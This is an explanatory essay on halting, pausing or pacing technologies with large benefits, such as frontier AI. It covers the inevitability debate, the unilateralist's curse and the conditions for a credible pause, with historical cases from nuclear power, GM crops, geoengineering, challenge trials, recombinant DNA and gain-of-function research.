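# Halting or slowing a technology with large benefits, and what makes a pause credible

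## What does it mean to halt or slow a technology?

Halting a technology means ceasing to develop or use it even though the work could continue, and slowing it means letting the work continue at a lower rate. Governments, companies and scientific communities have tried both, with technologies including weapons, drugs, human cloning and genetically modified crops. Since 2023, people inside and outside the AI industry have argued over whether to try it with artificial intelligence. Many of the people most worried about AI also expect great benefits from it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could help create a far better future, but that its capabilities might also outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools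 needed for a deliberate slowdown, which do not yet exist, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

### Bans, moratoriums, pauses and pacing

A ban forbids an activity with no plan to allow it again. A moratorium is a halt that lasts until those who imposed it decide to lift it. A pause is a halt after which everyone expects the work to resume. Pacing slows progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

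A prohibition that comes with a condition for lifting it is a moratorium, so the label on a proposal can mislead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the prohibition was to hold until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support.

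Confusion between pausing and pacing is more common. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down. He added that training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On the definitions above, he did not change his mind, though a reader who takes "slow down" to mean "pause" will think he did.

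Whether a rule pauses a technology or only paces it also depends on what the rule restricts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amounts that developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Such a cap only paces the technology by halting the growth of one input.

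A halt can also apply at different stages of the work. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" for a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A decision not to deploy is the weaker commitment, because the knowledge remains and anyone who changes their mind can restart quickly. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that bans curb research and commerce more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work in the open for institutions that obey the law, and businesses avoid lawsuits, but criminals are not held back in these ways. Decades of drug prohibition drastically cut scientific study of the drugs, while production and use remained widespread. A badly designed halt could therefore leave the work to careless people.

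A halt can come from an agreement among those doing the work, or from law, cost or public opposition. Maas's survey also includes stranger causes. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. The cause matters because it determines what would restart the work. A project stopped by cost can revive when prices fall, whereas an agreement can collapse as soon as one party suspects another of cheating. The cause also affects what we can learn from a case, since a machine abandoned because nobody could afford it is poor evidence that people can give up something they want. Maas concedes that motives are hard to untangle, but he thinks people are usually too pessimistic because they forget the weapons that nobody built.

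### Are technologies inevitable?

People often object that halts are futile because whatever can be invented will be invented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of this idea, the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

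The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight or fast calculation, not particular devices. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer, so blocking one of them would not have blocked computing. Bostrom reasons that people eventually reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. The second possibility is a problem for anyone planning a halt, because if the rest of science continues, the forbidden step gets easier every year and more people can take it.

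Bostrom also notes that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible yet too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or because people might never develop something they could have developed. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt its condition, expecting development to stop before it is complete. The conjecture also sets no deadline, which weakens it as a guide to policy. A technology that nobody has built after 300 years could still be built later, so no observation at any given date could refute the claim.

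Bostrom's conjecture leaves room for delay, since it is compatible with a capability arriving next year or in two centuries. He allows that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do. A capability can also be obtained without being used. This leaves enough room for a pause, because the people who propose one want to change when a technology arrives and which other technologies, laws and institutions are there by then. A permanent ban can succeed only if the conjecture is wrong or development stops altogether.

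How much people can change the course of technology depends on how path-dependent it is, meaning how much the technologies a society ends up with depend on where it started and on accidents along the way. People who believe that course is inevitable cite simultaneous invention as evidence. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, for example, cites a history of the electric light that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

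Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* examines how often researchers reach the same result separately. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, found that 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent team. Suppose that when one researcher drops an idea, the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year. The probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is then between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%.

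Some historical evidence supports this. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientific citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two camps' research topics grew less similar each year. When the Cold War ended, Soviet work helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

The estimate is rough, as Clancy acknowledges. It assumes a constant rate of rediscovery and treats all ideas alike, although independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people can see will be big. In a companion essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited: policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms tend to emerge eventually. That seems about right, and it suggests that a halt could delay AI but probably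 not prevent it permanently. Thousands of researchers and several governments are already pursuing AI, so it will not go undiscovered through neglect, as an obscure theorem can for decades. Even so, Maas notes that work on neural networks, the basis of today's systems, may have lost decades because early money and hardware favoured a rival approach.

### Why large benefits make a halt harder

The greater a technology's benefits, the more people lose by waiting for it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right, even a short pause will harm people who would have been cured sooner, though nobody will be able to identify them. It is also hard to halt the dangerous uses of AI without halting the good ones, because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning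 that both kinds of use rely on the same tools and knowledge.

When a technology has large benefits, more people also want to continue it. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when its infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, and when a single body decides and enforces. He thinks human reproductive cloning stayed banned simply because demand was so low. Demand for AI is enormous, and the critic Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for restraint. Huamani and Chan's Associated Press report, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), described a White House unwilling to lose the American lead over China. AI developers also have something to sell at every stage. Maas observes that states and companies have found it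 easier to abandon projects that were far from completion, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way.

Finally, the more valuable the technology, the more a party gains by secretly breaking a pause while its rivals keep to it. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each state would have this incentive even if all of them would be better off stopping together. Karpf argues against the fatalism that often follows. He says regulation changes which uses of a technology make money, so governments partly determine the private reward for racing.

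### The unilateralist's curse

A halt can fail even if everyone wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. When many actors can each take a step alone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the step is good, the most optimistic actor's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

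A project with a true value of −1 would leave the world worse off. If each actor estimates that value with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, any single actor has a probability *p* of about 16% of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. With *N* actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This rises from 16% for one actor to about 50% for four and 97% for twenty, even though each actor is no more reckless. The number twenty matches one of the paper's hypothetical cases, in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and nineteen decide against it.

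The arithmetic assumes independent errors. AI developers read much of the same evidence, so their mistakes overlap and the risk grows more slowly than the formula implies. The model also leaves out commercial motives, which increase the risk.

An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking what being the only one in favour would imply about their own estimate. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should proceed if they estimate the project's value at anything above zero. With two actors, each should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes this point against people who treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, arguing that it affects those who ignore their own fallibility. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's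 "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone in general. The original model gives that view some support, since having many independent actors makes it likely that someone will carry out a good project. The curse is a reason for caution about steps that may do great harm, but it doesn't establish whether AI is such a step.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. To make one, a company uses many thousands of specialised chips in data centres to adjust the numbers inside a large neural network. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and each error leads to a small correction. Developers measure its prediction error as pretraining loss, which they also express as perplexity; lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement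 learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not reflect this training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

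Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People currently design and run that research, with growing help from AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for the full version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and the company judged that "we are not there yet". Amodei uses the term for the partial version, which he says has begun across the industry.

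METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. If the estimate is even roughly right, a halt on release alone would not stop AI from speeding up AI development, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one.

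### What a credible halt needs

A halt is credible when each party has reason to keep it and reason to believe the others are keeping it. The parties first need a reason to halt that outweighs what they lose by delaying. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause lacked such a reason, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous systems. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on that research could greatly reduce the risk.

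They also need a stopping point that everyone can recognise, which is hard to choose because nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore recommends setting conservative limits early. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a series of limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would cross each one only after reaching a given milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

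A stopping point is only a promise unless compliance can be checked. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether the United States would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that China was honouring it, and whether China would pause while American firms held a lead. It is hard to see why either country would.

Finally, a halt needs a way to end. Most proposals to limit AI include one, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, because broad restrictions give up benefits for as long as they last. The exit also affects who will sign, since people who suspect that a pause will become a ban have good reason to refuse it. If lifting the halt requires every party's consent, the most pessimistic party decides how long it lasts, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

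## Which technologies with large benefits have been halted or slowed?

Two surveys collect cases in which people gave up or held back a promising technology. In the larger one, Matthijs Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, though he warned that many "need much further analysis" and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was, and how far each case carries over to AI, were subjective. His Verfassungsblog essay gives a sample. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, and a Soviet committee rejected OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would predict from rational self-interest or than people expected at the time,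 but he does not think it offers a reliable path for AI.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. It excludes technologies that nobody could afford. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials of vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more as plausible but unexamined, including genetically modified crops, airships, and the chlorofluorocarbons that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol.

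AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from the three case studies that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when enforceable rules back them up, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. By its own account, its biggest weakness is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. Society may have given up a trillion dollars in some of these cases, but any one company or government might have stood to gain closer to ten billion.

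### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities have completed only two reactors that they began after 1978, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, where construction started in 2013. No national law forbade others. The nuclear power case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) calls this almost a de facto moratorium and traces it to local protests. In the early 1960s, residents near San Francisco forced the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. Those organisations never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. But costs rose as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half finished. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those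 begun in the 1960s.

AI Impacts could not establish whether anyone intended this, but some opponents clearly did. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes consumer advocates who joined state hearings on electricity planning specifically to dismantle the economic case for nuclear power. Factors other than regulation also contributed. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account, cites cheaper gas as well as construction delays. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt nuclear plants because most of their costs come before they sell any power.

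Others blame the coal, oil and gas industries. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns, and members of Congress who received the money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles. But American utilities had stopped starting new reactor projects eight years before Chernobyl, so the accident can't explain why they stopped. It may help explain why they did not begin again, or why they gave up on some reactors that were under construction.

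AI Impacts estimates that if the United States could build reactors at South Korean costs, moving a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, in a market with annual sales of about $400 billion. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a reactor costs four times as much to build in the United States as in South Korea. At Korean construction costs, the price of electricity from a new American plant would fall from $150 to $60 per megawatt-hour, which AI Impacts takes to be about $20 cheaper than coal. The switch would also prevent carbon emissions and thousands of deaths from air pollution. The direct saving would be close to zero if the reactors replaced gas, which has taken over much of coal's share since 2010. American utilities have therefore had little financial reason to fight for reactors, even though the public would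 gain from cleaner air.

The halt applied only to building new reactors. Existing reactors still supplied 17% of American electricity in 2025, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, and the owners of two closed plants, one of them at Three Mile Island, plan to restart them. Other countries kept building. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese plants took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion per reactor.

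Germany and Italy come closer to a deliberate halt. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan. Fukushima also led Germany to phase out its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, against $0.2 billion saved on waste and accident risk. Both countries stopped by open political decision, at a known cost and without waiting for their neighbours, and both could buy other kinds of power.

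The slowdown perversely made nuclear power less safe. With few new reactors to replace them, old ones ran past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants are more likely to have accidents. The industry also lost the chance to learn by building. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer designs, so reactors stayed expensive, which further discouraged construction.

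### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the food supply. The EU had approved none since 1998, and it approved no more until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. People call this a de facto moratorium because approvals stopped when enough governments withheld their votes, without any law suspending them.

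The five governments had said they would end the halt once the EU adopted labelling and tracing rules, which it did in 2003. But European farmers still planted few genetically modified crops. Supermarkets had already dropped modified ingredients because customers disliked them, and since 2015 each member state has been free to ban cultivation on its own territory, which more than half have done. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown in Europe for long, mostly in Spain. The formal halt lasted about six years, but public opposition has kept these crops off most of Europe's farmland for more than twenty-five years.

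Europe's losses are hard to estimate. Farmers in North and South America adopted genetically modified crops rapidly because the crops made it cheaper to control weeds and insects, but European shoppers saw little benefit from the early varieties, which tasted the same and cost about the same. Europe also kept part of the benefit by importing modified soya to feed its livestock. The strongest commercial pressure came from the United States, Canada and Argentina, which complained to the World Trade Organization. It ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly. By then the moratorium had ended, and the ruling did not persuade Europeans to plant the crops.

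### Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. The geoengineering case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. These figures assume that the method works roughly as hoped. AI Impacts considers the risks, which include damage to the ozone layer and shifts in rainfall, much smaller than those of continued warming, though that judgement is confident given that nobody has tried the method at scale.

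The first barrier to geoengineering was a taboo among scientists, which kept publications on it to one or two a year until 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo with a paper calling for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But between 2010 and early 2023, researchers twice tried and failed to arrange experiments in the stratosphere. Most climate scientists opposed the technology, funding agencies followed their advice, and environmental groups lobbied against each experiment.

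The best-known attempt to test solar geoengineering outdoors was SCoPEx, a Harvard project that would have released a small amount of material from a balloon. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected to a flight in northern Sweden that would only have tested the equipment. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, written by opponents of the technology, calls Indigenous resistance central to the cancellation. Some scientists replied that avoiding research could be riskier than doing it. In the Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira warns that the world may one day need the technology urgently.

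The halt on geoengineering sustains itself because governments will not use it without evidence that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that could supply that evidence, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be safe. AI Impacts thinks this explains the lack of deployment better than the usual arguments, which are that international law is unclear and that countries fear weakening their efforts to cut emissions. Countries often act alone when international law is unclear, and they were already doing less about emissions than they should, so fear of weakening those efforts probably did not hold them back.

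Mexico announced a ban on geoengineering experiments in 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there without asking permission. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly under pressure from people who believe that aircraft already spray the population with chemicals. Meanwhile, support for research has grown. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), some scientists, environmentalists, officials and business leaders now want tests. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to a research programme that includes small outdoor trials, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles. The taboo worked best when only academics could break it, because they depend on grants and the good opinion of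 colleagues, which a company with private investors doesn't need.

### Human challenge trials in the COVID-19 pandemic

In an ordinary vaccine trial, thousands of volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need fewer people and less time. In 2020 an organisation called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to take part in a COVID-19 challenge trial. No such trial began until regulators had authorised the first vaccines.

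AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. A challenge trial takes two months, whereas the Pfizer and Moderna trials that began in July 2020 took about four. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so two months would have been worth roughly $0.8–1.8 trillion to that country alone.

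This calculation allows too little time for preparation. Before a challenge trial can start, researchers must manufacture the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that causes only mild illness. AI Impacts says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and might take as few as eight, but its estimate assumes that everything would have been ready by July 2020, four months after the first public proposals. Eight months of preparation from those proposals would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. AI Impacts also describes a plan that skips the preparation by exposing volunteers directly to sick patients. That might have saved six months, but AI Impacts calls this estimate very speculative, and the volunteers would have faced much greater danger.

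The two accounts also differ on who stopped the trials. AI Impacts emphasises institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical. Congress created the American system in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. A board that approves a harmful study can expect public disgrace, but it gets little credit for approving a valuable one and is seldom blamed for refusing. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, examines each institution's decisions and finds that speed influenced them more than ethics did. The US government spent over $18 billion on developing and manufacturing vaccines, and infections were so common that ordinary trials finished quickly. Pfizer and Moderna therefore saw no need for challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain of the virus in case its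 ordinary trial ran slowly, but that trial finished first. The US National Institutes of Health also had a strain made, which Anthony Fauci, one of its senior officials, called a "Plan C or D".

Rosenheck's account is more convincing for the first vaccines. Earlier preparation might still have helped, and if those vaccines had failed, not having a challenge trial ready could have been very harmful. The British government did prepare, giving £33.6 million to a group that wanted to study the disease as well as test vaccines. The researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, having selected people whose risk of death was about 1 in 250,000.

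No one had halted challenge trials in general, either. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, on 25 pathogens. IFP, a think tank that favours their wider use, cites a review of trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants. COVID-19 was a harder case because doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill.

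### Slowing without an agreement

In these cases, the people capable of doing the work never all agreed to stop. The five European governments came closest, but their declaration covered only the European market. In the other cases, people blocked a single step that they had power over. A regulator could demand another safety system, for example, or an advisory committee could withhold permission for a flight. They didn't have to decide whether the world should have the technology at all. Even a small group could succeed this way if the project needed a permit or a site and its sponsors lost money or patience while they waited.

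These halts needed no verification, because nobody had promised anything and a power station or a field of maize is hard to hide. They were also crude. American reactor builders never had a fixed standard to meet, and nobody has said what evidence would make an outdoor geoengineering experiment acceptable. A single shocking event could set policy for decades. Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors better, but much of the public took it as proof that nobody should build them.

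When a country halted a technology, work on it usually continued elsewhere. This was tolerable because most of the dangers grew with the amount of activity. A country that builds no reactors produces no reactor waste, even if France keeps building them. AI Impacts points out that AI may be different, since one sufficiently powerful system could endanger everybody. If so, even a halt as successful as the American one on reactors would fail, because a single country that continued could cause the harm the others had tried to avoid.

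### Could the same be done with AI?

Some of the technologies on these lists were probably never very tempting. Maas includes Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites were better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time also limited their range. He expects this objection and argues that people also make the opposite error of assuming that any abandoned technology must have been unworkable and that states would otherwise have raced to build it. He could be right about many cases, but only detailed research into each decision can show which, and most of his 160 candidates have not been studied in that detail.

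The way the surveys select cases is a bigger problem. AI Impacts looked for examples of resistance, and those it found show that resistance is possible but not how often it succeeds, because nobody has counted the failures in the same way. Maas thinks his list is too short, since a technology that nobody built leaves few records. *Technologies in Decline* makes a related complaint, that scholars have studied the rise of technologies far more than their fall. Both points may be true, but neither helps establish a success rate, which would require a list of every serious attempt to stop a technology, whatever the outcome. The lists also count halts that have not ended yet. Someone compiling them in 2005 would have recorded the taboo on geoengineering research as a success, but Crutzen broke it in 2006.

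In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) cite failed attempts to control technologies. Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, smugglers evaded British bans on exporting machinery, and American restrictions on encryption software collapsed in the 1990s. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in concluding that nobody can prevent it. But they make a good point that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else could replace them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

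Human cloning is the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly told its readers that cloning was the future and they should get used to it. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that people have only been able to do it for about a generation. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that no outcome could disprove this reasoning. If people adopt a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, then either it didn't or they will adopt it later. Drago also points to renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. That is good evidence that people can steer technology, but governments did it by paying for an alternative, so it would be a precedent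 for halting AI only if someone could offer a safer substitute that did most of the same things.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, which argues for building the means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide, concedes that the precedents are weak because earlier cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before its development must stop. An AI company also keeps much of the revenue from its models, whereas most of the benefit of cleaner air or a cooler planet goes to people other than those who provide it.

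*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites US regulations only to show that societies can stop things. It notes that the United States restricts new drugs, housing and nuclear power, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. It says that much of this regulation does more harm than good, but argues that it would be absurd for a society to obstruct medicine and cheap energy and then decide that it was powerless to obstruct a technology that would kill everyone. It also proposes a narrow ban that would leave existing chatbots in use and allow medical AI under supervision.

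Most of their examples are domestic restrictions, such as Ohio's licensing of hairdressers, which give no foreign rival an advantage. But they also argue that a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence that kills its own people along with everyone else, so leaders who believed this would happen would have no reason to race. On this view, the obstacle is that most leaders do not believe it. The argument is sound if the danger is as certain as they think. But a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 5% or 10% still sees a possible gain from building superintelligence, and still fears that a rival will build it first. None of the four technologies in these cases put a government in that position.

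## What happened when researchers agreed, or were asked, to stop?

Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop work they were able and eager to do. Other halts began when a government withheld funding or asked for restraint. Most well-documented cases come from biology. In physics and cryptography, researchers have more often kept working and withheld their results.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. By 1973 other researchers in California had found an easier way to join and copy DNA, which meant that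 many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

In April 1974 Berg and a small group of leading scientists met at MIT and wrote an open letter, which *Science* published in July. They asked colleagues to postpone the experiments they considered most dangerous. Time's *DOOMSDAY* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg's group could not punish anyone who ignored the letter, and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That claim can cover only open science, since nobody could inspect Soviet weapons laboratories.

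The halt ended seven months later, in February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with lawyers and journalists. Nobody could measure the risks without doing some of the experiments, so the scientists agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to their best guess of its risk. Ordinary laboratory practice would be enough for the safest work, while riskier work would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. Its grantees had to follow them, but private companies did not.

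The best-known breach came in 1977, after the moratorium, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing rivals to copy the rat gene for insulin and used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. By the end of the decade, most biologists had decided that the dangers were much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster, but it delayed the research by only a few months.

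Asilomar's critics object that most of the people who drew up the rules wanted to do the experiments. Even a fairly sympathetic retrospective, The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes the participants as an "elite group". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Some of the scientists' employers also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and Berg knew about the plan. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

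Some evidence suggests that the scientists' rules were not especially lenient. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The residents let the work proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra safeguards. So people with no stake in the research reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. But this does not address Kennedy's complaint about who had the right to decide.

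Self-interest may also have helped the moratorium succeed. Researchers had reason to fear that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not show restraint, and those who waited could expect to resume soon. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to repeat. In 1975 most of the scientists worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but many of their successors work for companies.

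### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers responded to the outcry with a 60-day halt, announced in January 2012. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The researchers then lifted it themselves, saying they had explained the benefits and that several governments had reviewed their safety rules.

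The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) attributes it to accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Federal agencies stopped awarding new money for experiments likely to make those viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. They also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, but had no power over work funded by other governments or private donors.

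The pause affected 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten of them, including studies of MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. The exemptions reduced the harm the pause did, but they also let nearly half the projects it was supposed to stop go ahead.

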